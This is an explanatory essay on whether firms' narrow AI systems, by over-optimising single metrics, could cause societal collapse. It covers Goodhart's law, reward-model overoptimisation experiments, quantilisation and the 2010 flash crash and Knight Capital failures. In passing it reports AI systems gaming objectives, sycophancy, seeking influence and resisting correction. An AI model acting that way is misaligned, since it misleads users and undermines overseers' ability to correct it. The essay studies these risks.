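# Can narrow AI systems deployed by firms cause societal collapse by over-optimising a single metric?

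## What is being claimed, and what would have to be true?

Some writers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring a society down without being more capable than any human, though arguments for such a collapse usually involve a machine that is. In their account, many firms each run AI systems that optimise a single measure, such as profit, minutes of attention or cost per task, and nobody stops those systems before they ruin the workers, customers, knowledge or trust that the firms depend on. These systems do the jobs their owners gave them, unlike a feared superintelligence that has its own goals, outwits people and takes power from them. The harm comes from how many owners give their systems similar jobs and how long they keep doing so.

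In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) gave a simple example of this, an imaginary bottle factory whose controls are set to maximise productivity. The machinery does so, and by the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he is bankrupt and has a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy.

For a whole society to be in trouble, the same thing would have to happen across most of an economy, not just in one factory. Suppose every large retailer runs software that lowers labour cost per order. Each retailer cuts staff and hours and its figures improve, but the people who lose those wages buy less from all of them. An essay from the think tank CIRSD describes this spiral, in which job losses weaken consumer demand and weaker demand puts more people out of work, all before machines overtake human intelligence.

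### Terms

A *metric* is a number that someone wants to raise, such as bottles produced in Wiener's factory. It stands in for something people value but do not measure directly, such as a healthy business. An *optimiser* is any process, in software or in an organisation, that keeps changing its actions to raise a score. The factory's control program is one, and so is a plant manager with a quota and a bonus. *Over-optimisation* starts when further gains in the metric reduce the thing it stands for, which in the factory happens with the first bottle nobody will buy. A *stopping rule* is any condition that ends or limits the pursuit of the metric, such as a cap on inventory, a budget, a risk limit, a manager's decision or a law.

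*Human inputs* are what firms and their AI systems need from people: labour and skill, spending, knowledge and data, attention and trust. The bottle factory runs out of customer spending. A newspaper that fills its site with misleading headlines erodes its readers' trust, and that loss takes longer to show up in the accounts.

*Narrow AI* means a system built for, or confined to, one task or one objective. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) contrasted programs that play chess or Jeopardy, the standard examples at the time, with general AI, which could do most of the tasks that humans can.

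*Societal collapse* is a rapid, lasting and widespread loss of a society's capacity to feed, protect and govern its members. Neither a recession nor the end of an industry counts. The definition is strict because a looser one could treat a decade of poor job prospects for translators as evidence of collapse.

### General models on narrow metrics

By 2026 many firms were deploying general models such as ChatGPT, which can draft contracts, write code and answer customer complaints. A firm has *narrowly deployed* such a model if it sets the model to optimise a single metric, even though the model's abilities are broad.

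Consumer chatbots are a familiar example. A comment piece in the Greek daily Τα Νέα, *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), argues that companies made the chatbot the main way into AI chiefly for commercial reasons, because conversation draws users into deeper engagement. It cites a warning from Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, that adding advertisements to this dynamic risks manipulation. OpenAI says that advertisements do not affect ChatGPT's answers. The piece is mainly evidence that companies have an incentive to maximise engagement. It does not measure what ChatGPT's training rewards, and a company can have this incentive without acting on it.

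Most of the argument about metrics also applies to general models. If a call centre chooses between assistants only by how fast they close tickets, it will get one that closes tickets fast, whatever else that assistant can do.

The idea that the software is too limited to represent the harm it causes applies poorly to general models. A rostering program has no representation of a tired nurse, but a general model can describe burnout and may well answer yes if someone asks it whether a roster is a bad idea. With general models, the argument therefore has to depend more on the firm's failure to ask for that warning or act on it. A second problem is that wider abilities give a model more ways to raise the metric, including ways that take months of planning against people who resist. A system that did that would be hard to distinguish from the power-seeking machine that the claim was supposed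 to do without.

### The five premises

The argument needs all of these to be true.

1. *Firms hand consequential decisions to systems that raise one metric.* The evidence has to come from actual deployments: which decisions, which number, and whether a person can overrule the output in practice. An article in Scientific American points to algorithmic management, software that directs and supervises workers, which it ties to wage theft and describes as increasingly common. Those decisions clearly matter to the worker. Whether the software raises one number, with nothing else in the scale, is a further question.

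2. *Past some point, raising the metric damages what it omits.* Formal results on proxies can show when this has to happen. The argument also needs measured cases in which the score kept climbing while the thing behind it fell. An anecdote about a gamed score is weak support, since a metric can leave out a great deal and still do more good than harm over the range in which a firm uses it.

3. *What it omits includes human inputs on which the metric itself depends.* This calls for a loop. The system has to wear down skill, spending, data or trust, and the loss has to come back and depress the system's own score. A factory that poisons a river does real harm, but if the factory has no use for the river there is no loop, only what economists call an *externality*: a cost that an actor causes and others bear, so that the actor has no reason of its own to limit it.

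4. *Neither the system, the firm, its rivals nor the state stops it in time.* That is four failures, and "in time" means before the damage is past repair. The useful evidence is about delay (how long the harm takes to become visible) and about who acted once it was. A regulator that steps in late, but before the loss is permanent, counts against the premise.

5. *The damage spreads beyond the firm and cannot be undone.* Spread needs a channel. One candidate is a *commons*, a resource that many draw on and no single user has reason enough to maintain, such as a pool of trained workers. Another is a fall in spending that hits every seller at once. Irreversibility needs separate proof, namely that recovery fails even after somebody switches the optimiser off.

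The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all five together about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are only an illustration, but they show how quickly moderate doubts about each premise add up.

Premises 3 and 4 are also in tension. If a firm's profit depends on its customers' wages or its staff's skill, then damage to them will sooner or later reduce that profit, and a fall in its metric is the one warning a metric-driven firm is sure to notice. The argument therefore holds only if the warning comes too late or other firms bear the losses. If firms stopped needing people altogether, premise 3 would be false, though an economy that can do without people is a separate worry.

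### Three outcomes

The damage from over-optimisation varies widely in scale, and much of the disagreement about this claim comes from conflating three different outcomes.

*Self-correcting damage* ends because the harm itself stops the activity causing it. Wiener's bottle factory is an example. The owner loses everything, but bankruptcy stops production, and his creditors can sell the machines to someone who pays attention to orders.

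*Ruin of one industry or resource* means that a trade or a fishery is lost for good while the society around it continues. *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick's essay on AI and market incentives, retells a case from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1950s, engineers at the University of California, Davis, developed a mechanical tomato harvester that was enormously productive but so expensive that only growers with plenty of capital could buy one. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs were lost. The case fits the category a little awkwardly, since tomato production continued. A way of making a living disappeared, along with much of what it had supported in the surrounding communities, but California could still feed and govern itself.

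The third result, *societal collapse*, requires lasting harm to food, security and government at the same time. If someone stops the optimiser in time, premise 4 fails and the damage is self-correcting. If nobody does and the harm stays within one trade, that trade is destroyed but the rest of premise 5 is not met. Even many ruined trades are not evidence of collapse unless something connects them.

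### Where the claim comes from

Wiener's article grew out of a lecture he gave in December 1959, and its main example of a machine escaping its maker's control was a checkers program. Learning programs could by then beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener thought a machine could be dangerous without surpassing human intelligence, if it was better than people at its task and worked too fast for them to follow, because their criticism would come long after it could be useful. He thought the power to switch the machine off would not help much either, and compared the operators to a patient with ataxia, who cannot stand because he has no reliable sense of where his limbs are, even though his muscles work. He also compared the machine to magic in folk tales and ghost stories, which grants wishes literally, as when a wish for £200 comes true as compensation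 for a son's death. He warned that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is what they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

That covers premise 2 and a good part of premise 4. But Wiener's only national-scale example is a machine that learns from war games how to fight a push-button war, and wins on points while the country is destroyed. A single machine controlling the missiles is very different from ten thousand firms tracking metrics on dashboards.

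Krakovna's essay is less closely related to this claim than its title suggests. The computer scientist I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Krakovna, a machine learning researcher, argued that general AI would threaten humanity even if no such explosion could happen. She used narrow systems to illustrate, on a small scale, failures that she expected to be far worse in general AI. In one experiment, a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, was supposed to design an oscillator circuit. It instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up the required oscillation from nearby computers. She also cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that when an objective leaves out variables people care about, an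 optimiser is likely to push those variables to extremes, as a self-driving car might if its only instruction were to reach the airport as fast as possible. Her essay supports premise 2 for narrow systems but does not address whether they could do lasting harm to a society.

The modern form of this mechanism comes from *What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Trial and error can find out what gets Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Christiano argued that machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to reach, and so strengthens the bias institutions already have towards them. Corporations serve consumers as measured by profit, and eventually, he wrote, this mostly means manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. In his account, people notice the problems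 and fix the metrics for a while, but the fixing becomes too complicated for human reasoning and turns into trial and error itself, aimed at some other measurable target. Large-scale reform then runs into "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals", and states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

This is the fullest case for premise 4 in the early literature, but it is a sketch, with no model or data on how strong the resistance to reform would be. It also does not end in collapse. In the first part of Christiano's essay, people grow richer for a while and there is no single moment of failure, but humans lose their influence over where society is going. The breakdown comes in the second part, when automated systems fail in a cascade, and the underlying cause there is AI that seeks influence for itself. In the comments, Christiano accepted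 "total collapse of society" as a fair description of that ending. The claim that metric-chasing firms will bring about collapse therefore combines the cause from the first part with the ending from the second.

It is also doubtful that Christiano had narrow AI in mind. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong post, treats the first part of his essay as a story about special-purpose AI that pursues easy goals well past the point where they track what people want, and questions whether that is likely enough to worry about. *Sam Clarke's shortform* summarises the same essay as a story about agentic systems, which act towards goals on their own and gradually become more intelligent and more general. Christiano's comments support Clarke's reading. He expected possibly catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before the "singularity", when technological growth runs out of human control.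 He also said that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Carl Shulman, replying in the same thread, thought the intermediate states could not last. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to reverse things like click-maximising on Facebook, and people who had lost the power to reverse them to go on to lose nearly all control over the future. If he is right, the harm done by narrow systems mostly corrects itself. This is his judgement rather than a finding, and the obvious way to test it is against the history of engagement-driven feeds.

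Recent writing on the dangers of AI short of general intelligence is mostly about misuse rather than over-optimisation of a metric. *The AI safety debate is all wrong*, an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, names human misuse of non-superintelligent AI as the most immediate danger. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* leads with bioweapons and cyberattacks, which require a malicious user but no metric, and it ties loss of control to general AI. Two of its examples are closer to the collapse argument: the upheaval in the job market for translators, and the extreme sycophancy (flattery and ready agreement) of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the article says may have played a significant role in several suicides. The article acknowledges that such harms are not yet on a catastrophic scale and argues that they could grow, but it doesn't explain how.

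## Why does pushing one metric hard damage what the metric leaves out?

Premise 2, that raising a metric past some point damages what it omits, is close to Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version distinguishes a metric that has only stopped being informative from one that does harm when pursued further, and the collapse argument depends on that harm.

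### Four ways a metric fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted these failures by mechanism.

- *Regressional*: choosing by an imperfect measure also chooses for the errors in it. A firm that promotes the salespeople with the best quarter promotes some who were lucky.
- *Extremal*: a relationship that held in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Among call-centre staff who take six to ten minutes per call, the faster ones may well be more skilled, but someone who averages one minute is probably hanging up on people.
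- *Causal*: acting on the metric breaks the link that made it informative. A retailer sees that loyalty-card holders spend more and gives every shopper a card. Spending stays flat, because the big spenders had signed up for the card as a result of shopping there so often.
- *Adversarial*: people with goals of their own respond to the metric. A bank pays its staff for each account opened, and they open accounts that no customer asked for.

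These differ a good deal in how much damage they can do. Regressional error is unavoidable, since no measure is exact, but it is mild. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out a simple case in which the metric is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the true value does, job candidates who score 10 points above average are, on average, only 5 points better than average. Those who score 20 points above average are 10 points better, so choosing higher scorers still yields better candidates on average. If regressional error were the only problem, true value would always rise with the metric and over-optimisation would never begin.

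Extremal failure is more dangerous because it can reverse the relationship between the metric and the goal. *Embedded Agency (2019)*, a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, describes it as coming "often with little or no warning". The call centre's records of six-minute calls contain no data on what happens when calls last one minute.

Causal failure can also reinforce itself. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem (2026)* gives the example of predictive policing, where the purpose is to reduce crime but the software predicts where crime will occur. Heavily patrolled areas produce more arrests, and the next model, trained on those arrests, sends even more police there. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI (2020)* argues that the online environment and current business practices aggravate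 such failures.

### Competition for a shared resource

The four variants describe how a metric stops tracking its target, but they don't explain why raising the metric should use up things nobody was measuring. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mechanism in which the measured and unmeasured things compete for the same resource.

Take a hospital that cares about the number of patients seen, the quality of care, staff rest and staff training. All four draw on the same staff hours. The hospital gives its rostering software only the number of patients seen. In general terms, the owner of the system values L attributes of the world, and the metric refers to J of them, where J is smaller than L. The model makes four assumptions:

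1. The owner's value rises with every attribute.
2. A single constraint limits all the attributes together, and more of any one uses up more of what the constraint allows.
3. Each attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall.
4. The optimiser changes the world step by step, always within the constraint, and eventually pushes the metric as high as it will go.

The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. To see why, suppose the process has settled, so the metric is at its highest point, but staff still have more than the minimum rest. Cutting that rest slightly would free hours for seeing more patients, which would raise the metric. This contradicts the assumption that the metric was already at its highest point. The result holds even if nothing in the software is designed to reduce rest, because any hour spent on rest could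 be used to raise the score.

An omitted attribute's minimum may be tolerable, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem gives the exact conditions for serious harm. It concerns the set of all feasible states of the world that are at least as good as a given level of value. If this set is *compact* (closed and bounded) for every level, then optimising any incomplete metric eventually takes value below any level you name, provided the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the set isn't compact for some level, an optimiser can push at least one incomplete metric to its limit without this guaranteed loss. Loosely, compactness means that moving the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

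They also give a more familiar condition that is enough to ensure this abstract one. Call the extra value from an attribute, per unit of the resource it uses, its *sensitivity*. The familiar condition has three parts. First, each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually approaches zero. Second, value and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute. Third, every attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resource per unit. The first part is ordinary diminishing returns, which most goods have.

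### A worked example

Let value be ln x + ln y, where x and y share the budget x + y = 10. The metric measures only x.

| x (the metric) | y (omitted) | Value, ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Up to x = 5 the metric is a good guide to value, so anyone who checked it in that range would conclude that it works. Between 5 and 9 the metric rises by 80% while value falls by about a third. Raising the metric another 10%, from 9 to 9.9, reduces value from 2.20 to just below zero.

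The losses accelerate because raising x adds value at a rate of 1/x, while the matching drop in y removes it at a rate of 1/y. At x = 9 the loss is 9 times the gain, and at x = 9.9 it is 99 times. The zero on a logarithmic scale depends on the choice of units, but the accelerating loss doesn't. If value is instead the product xy, which ranks every state the same way, it falls from 25 to 9 to 0.99 as x rises from 5 to 9 to 9.9.

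Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender whose designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. This limit represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The metric includes only revenue and engagement quality. In their simulation, as the recommender optimises this metric, total value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly.

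The size of that drop depends heavily on the constraint. The constraint here uses squares, so a negative value for diversity would use up attention just as a positive one does, and pushing diversity below zero would not help the optimiser. The final total is therefore about 14.1, against a best possible 20. This loss is far smaller than the one in the logarithmic example.

In this model the system's owner bears the losses, whereas the collapse argument concerns attributes that often matter most to someone else, such as a nurse's sleep. The mathematics still applies if "value" means value to society, but it is less clear who would correct the metric. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an owner can secure steady gains by repeatedly replacing the metric with whatever currently matters most, as long as the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. An owner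 has less reason to do this when other people bear the losses.

### When the result fails

If the metric x and the omitted attribute y did not share a budget, raising x would not reduce y. Many business improvements work this way. A bakery that fixes a badly insulated oven, for example, gets more bread from the same fuel. The budget can also grow. If better technology doubles it to 20 and the optimiser gives 90% to the metric, then x = 18, y = 2 and value is 3.58, higher than anything possible under the old budget. The theorem assumes a fixed constraint, so it doesn't show whether growth would outpace diversion. If the optimiser keeps going, though, y still ends at its minimum.

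Setting a minimum for the omitted attribute limits the damage. If y cannot fall below 2, the process stops at x = 8 with a value of 2.77, 14% below the best outcome. A legal minimum rest period between shifts works this way if it protects actual rest and not just the hours on a timesheet. But people can only set a minimum for an attribute they already know needs protecting.

Weak optimisation also limits the damage. An optimiser that can't push x past 6 leaves value at 3.18, barely below the peak. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies much more powerful systems with fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not how the system achieves them. It finds conditions under which a sufficiently capable optimiser will almost always produce a catastrophe. Specifying a safe objective would take an impractical amount of information about what people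 want.

Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable results. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded based on outages and simulation tests. An agent acting at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted, let alone do serious harm. They also describe most known cases of systems exploiting loopholes in their objectives as benign. This counts against the claim about narrow AI, because the catastrophe in their model comes from extraordinary competence. A narrow system could still be extremely good at its one task, but their result is about agents that can reshape the world as a whole.

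The remaining exception concerns random error in the metric. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns, and *light-tailed* otherwise, as with people's heights. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the metric as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error, and consider an optimiser that accepts only options with ever higher U. If X is light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, expected true value keeps rising indefinitely. (The theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than light tails.) If X has a much heavier tail than V, most top-scoring options have an extreme error, and in the limit their expected true value is no better than that of an option picked at random.

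Despite its name, catastrophic Goodhart therefore wastes effort but leaves people no worse off than if nobody had optimised at all. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call this case weak and distinguish it from a strong case, in which further optimisation does harm. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure determines which case occurs.

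The good result requires error that is independent of true value as well as light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but only middling options have any error. The highest scores then come from middling options, and true value stops rising however selective the optimiser becomes. A shared budget breaks independence more directly, because every unit of x comes out of y. In the worked example, value collapses even though there is no random error of any kind.

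### Measurements in trained models

The best measurements of over-optimisation come from language models. Developers commonly train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust the language model to score well on it. The reward model's score is the metric, and people's actual preferences are the target.

Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced them with the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called "gold" scores. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between answers. They then optimised against the small models, either with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model by trial and error, or with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score rose and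 then fell while the small model's score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which expresses how far the system's choices have moved from those of the original model. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. On this curve the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. To give a sense of scale, if the best choice came from about 19 answers, it would take around 8,100 answers to lose the whole gain. So the decline here is gradual, unlike the cliff in the worked example. Larger language models got less benefit from optimisation but did not over-optimise more, and their scores peaked at almost the same distance as those of smaller ones.

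The curve was also predictable. Gao and colleagues chose its formula using experiments with n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it with n up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* found that their formula for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. In that study, correcting for the length of answers didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

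Regressional error alone cannot produce the decline. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found rewards that looked light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors. Under their theorem, true value would not decline if such errors were independent of it. They think the errors are probably not independent, and that answers which exploit the reward model's mistakes also tend to have features people dislike. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have had heavier tails.

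Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer models to see how much the amount of data matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the models learning from it had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The best achievable gold score grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that curve continued, repeating the improvement made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. The pattern also held when they added noise that flipped a third of the preferences, though a plain logarithm then fitted about as well.

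Based on their theory, Aouad and colleagues advise that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. Setting it lower misses some available improvement, while setting it higher risks over-optimisation. They have not yet tested the theory against human preferences, and it assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed.

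These experiments all support premise 2 for systems that choose between pieces of text. They include no workers or customers whose time the system can use up, and a second reward model is a much more clearly defined target than a hospital's idea of good care. But they show that, under ordinary training methods and without a freak accident, a metric can keep improving while its target gets worse.

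### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can find the point at which to stop optimising general-purpose AI, and that developers therefore need a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. If this is right, premise 4 becomes easier to defend, because a firm can hardly plan to stop at a point it cannot find.

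Part of their paper is a proof that uses standard learning theory. It divides the gap between a trained model and the ideal one into three errors: the available designs may not include the ideal model, the training data are only a sample, and training ends before it finds the best solution. None of these errors can be negative, so the gap closes only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice. The proof shows that a gap exists, but not that it is large or that more optimisation will widen it.

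Maier and colleagues base their account of strong optimisation on work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and on a 2025 follow-up by Majka and El-Mhamdi. They acknowledge that those results cover particular families of distributions. They consider the harmful case a "plausible default" because general-purpose systems can go wrong in so many ways that the metric leaves unconstrained. This judgement is reasonable but unproven. Their further conclusion, that humans lose control, depends on capable agents that resist correction, so it doesn't apply to a rostering program.

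The claim about the breaking point is an inference. It holds that because nobody can write the true goal as a formula, nobody can calculate the gap between goal and metric, and so nobody knows how heavy the tail of that gap is or when harm begins. The weak step is assuming that the gap can't be estimated without a formula. A hospital can't write a formula for good care, but it can ask experienced doctors to judge the care of fifty patients a month while it gradually tightens the roster. Their judgements are noisy samples of the true goal, and a curve fitted to them may show when the quality of care is nearing its peak. Gao and colleagues used much the same method to predict results well beyond their original data, although they could get unlimited answers from their gold model at almost no cost.

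Sampling fifty ordinary cases reveals little about the extremes, and a sudden change of regime outside the recorded range may not show up in the data at all. So Maier and colleagues are right if they mean that no firm can have a guarantee in advance. They also set aside *performativity*, the effect of a system on the environment it learns from, because research on it is still too preliminary for their argument. Performativity may be the bigger difficulty for firms. Nurses resign and customers change their habits in response to the software, so last year's curve can describe people who no longer behave that way.

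A firm that fails to predict the peak can still notice that y has started to fall. In the worked example, a firm that checked y regularly and turned back at x = 6 would have lost only about 1% of the value available.

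## Can the system or the firm tell when to stop?

In the worked example, turning back at x = 6 requires a judgement that 6 is enough. The program could make that judgement as part of how it chooses actions. The firm that runs the program could also make it, by setting a budget or a limit, or by giving someone the authority to switch the program off. Premise 4 requires both the program and the firm to fail, and then rivals and the state as well.

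### Judgement inside the system

A maximiser ranks the available actions by score and takes the top one, however high the scores already are. If a rostering program can fit in 200 patients or 201, it picks 201, and it would also pick 301 over 300. It stops only when no action raises the score further, which can happen early if the score includes costs. For example, a program that maximises a bottle factory's profit stops adding shifts once the extra wages exceed the extra sales. Harms left out of the score have no such effect, so a program that counts only patients will not schedule fewer of them because the nurses are exhausted.

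A maximiser with a fixed target may not stop when it appears to have met it. Suppose the score is 1 if the factory makes at least 1,000 bottles and 0 otherwise. The program can still raise its expected score by making 1,050 in case some break, and then by counting them again, because each step slightly raises the chance that the total is at least 1,000.

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people and firms can rarely work out the best option, so they instead search until they find one that is good enough, and then stop. He called this *satisficing*. A satisficing program would accept the first roster that covers, say, 180 patients. In the worked example, a satisficer that starts at low values of x and works upwards stops when it reaches its threshold of 6, close to the peak.

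The firm gives up any gain above the threshold, including harmless ones such as the bakery's better oven. It also has to know where to set the threshold, since the same satisficer would go far past the peak with a threshold of 9. The program takes the first roster that passes, whether it reaches 180 patients through better scheduling of the clinics or by cancelling breaks. Simon also observed that people raise their standards when good options are easy to find, and a firm that raises its target after every good quarter is slowly going back to maximising.

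In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisation*, which limits how far a program can depart from ordinary behaviour. The program starts with a collection of ordinary actions, such as the rosters that experienced managers tend to draw up, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q, perhaps the best 10%. If the managers' rosters lead to a serious accident once in 10,000 times, the program's rosters will do so at most once in 1,000, because drawing from only a tenth of the collection makes any given roster at most ten times as likely to be picked. In general, expected harm rises by a factor of at most 1/q. A maximiser, which always picks the top-scoring roster, has no such bound, because that roster may be the dangerous one.

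The bound covers harms that nobody has thought to measure, which a legal minimum can't do. But a quantiliser never finds anything better than the best ordinary action, and it usually picks something worse. It also repeats whatever is wrong with ordinary practice. The bound applies to one decision at a time, so a hospital chain that draws up 1,000 rosters a year could still expect up to one serious accident a year.

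A bound based on the harm each action does by itself also doesn't cover harm that appears only when everyone acts alike, a gap that matters for the collapse argument. One hospital that cuts training does little harm, because it can hire nurses who trained elsewhere, so its roster looks safe. But if every hospital chooses from the leanest tenth of rosters, there may soon be no such nurses to hire.

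In *early stopping*, a common practice in machine learning, developers set some data aside, test the model on it during training, and stop when those results get worse, even if results on the training data are still improving. Maier and colleagues cite it as a case of developers deliberately leaving optimisation incomplete. It gives up some performance on the training measure, and it works only if the check is closer to the real goal than that measure is. Suppose a call centre trains an assistant to close tickets quickly and sets a thousand tickets aside. Measuring how fast the assistant closes those tickets will show whether it has merely memorised the others, but the firm would have to ring customers to find out whether their problems were solved.

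All three methods can work, but each needs an input that the program cannot supply for itself and that, in practice, the firm supplies. One method needs a threshold, another needs a fraction and a set of ordinary actions, and the third needs a better measure.

### Judgement inside the firm

Firms had stopping rules long before they had software. A budget limits the resources an activity can use, however good its results look. A risk limit caps how much the firm can hold or lose at one time. Human review means a person checks a recommendation before the firm acts on it. A shutdown procedure specifies who can halt a system and on what evidence, ideally without requiring them to find the cause of the problem first.

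These rules also have drawbacks. Budgets stop good projects along with bad ones, and a reviewer who has to approve 500 rosters a day will soon approve them without reading them. Whether the rules work often depends on details such as whether a limit blocks an action or only appears on somebody's screen, and on how much a system can do before a person reacts. Official documents describe three failures that ran at very different speeds.

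### The flash crash, May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as fast. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces part of their summary.

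At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group had begun to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The selling program's rule was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, according to the investigators' description quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). The rule took no account of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

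A 9% rule limits the seller to a small part of the market, but it treats volume as a sign that there are buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the early selling, according to CNNMoney (2010), but such firms rarely want to hold contracts for long. If they pass the contracts back and forth, volume rises and the program sells more, even though no one has bought them to hold.

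FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Over those 13 minutes, traders who wanted a lasting change in their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at CME, the exchange where E-Minis trade, halted trading in them for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover. The program kept selling until 2:51, unloading the remaining 40,000 or so contracts into a rising market at more than twice its earlier pace.

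A five-second pause stopped the fall. It was simpler than the selling program and worked without information about who was selling or why. An advisory committee later judged that the pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee was concerned five seconds might not be enough after major news.

The harm spread beyond the firm. Many of the almost 8,000 shares and funds that traded that day fell by 5%, 10% or even 15%, and people who sold near the bottom lost money. But prices largely recovered that afternoon. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall this one program caused, because investors were already nervous about European debt.

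### Knight Capital, August 2012

The broker Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. In 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, it built up positions that cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, traces this to a stopping rule that was no longer in the software.

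Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old piece of code in the router once counted the shares traded and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using that code in 2003 but left it on its servers, and in 2005 it moved the counter without retesting the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of the router's eight servers. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on the old code. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, the old code ran. Without its counter, it kept sending orders and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

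Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the stray positions, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. By the time the trading stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The main risk screen showed positions but not their limits, and it gave no alerts. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but staff generally did not read such messages. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, but the router had none.

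Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect the router, so its technicians looked for the cause while the trading continued. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

The SEC had already tried to prevent this kind of accident with a rule, adopted in November 2010, that required brokers to have controls that block orders above a preset capital limit. Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm met the rule after a review that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, and it responded with fixes for that system. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule.

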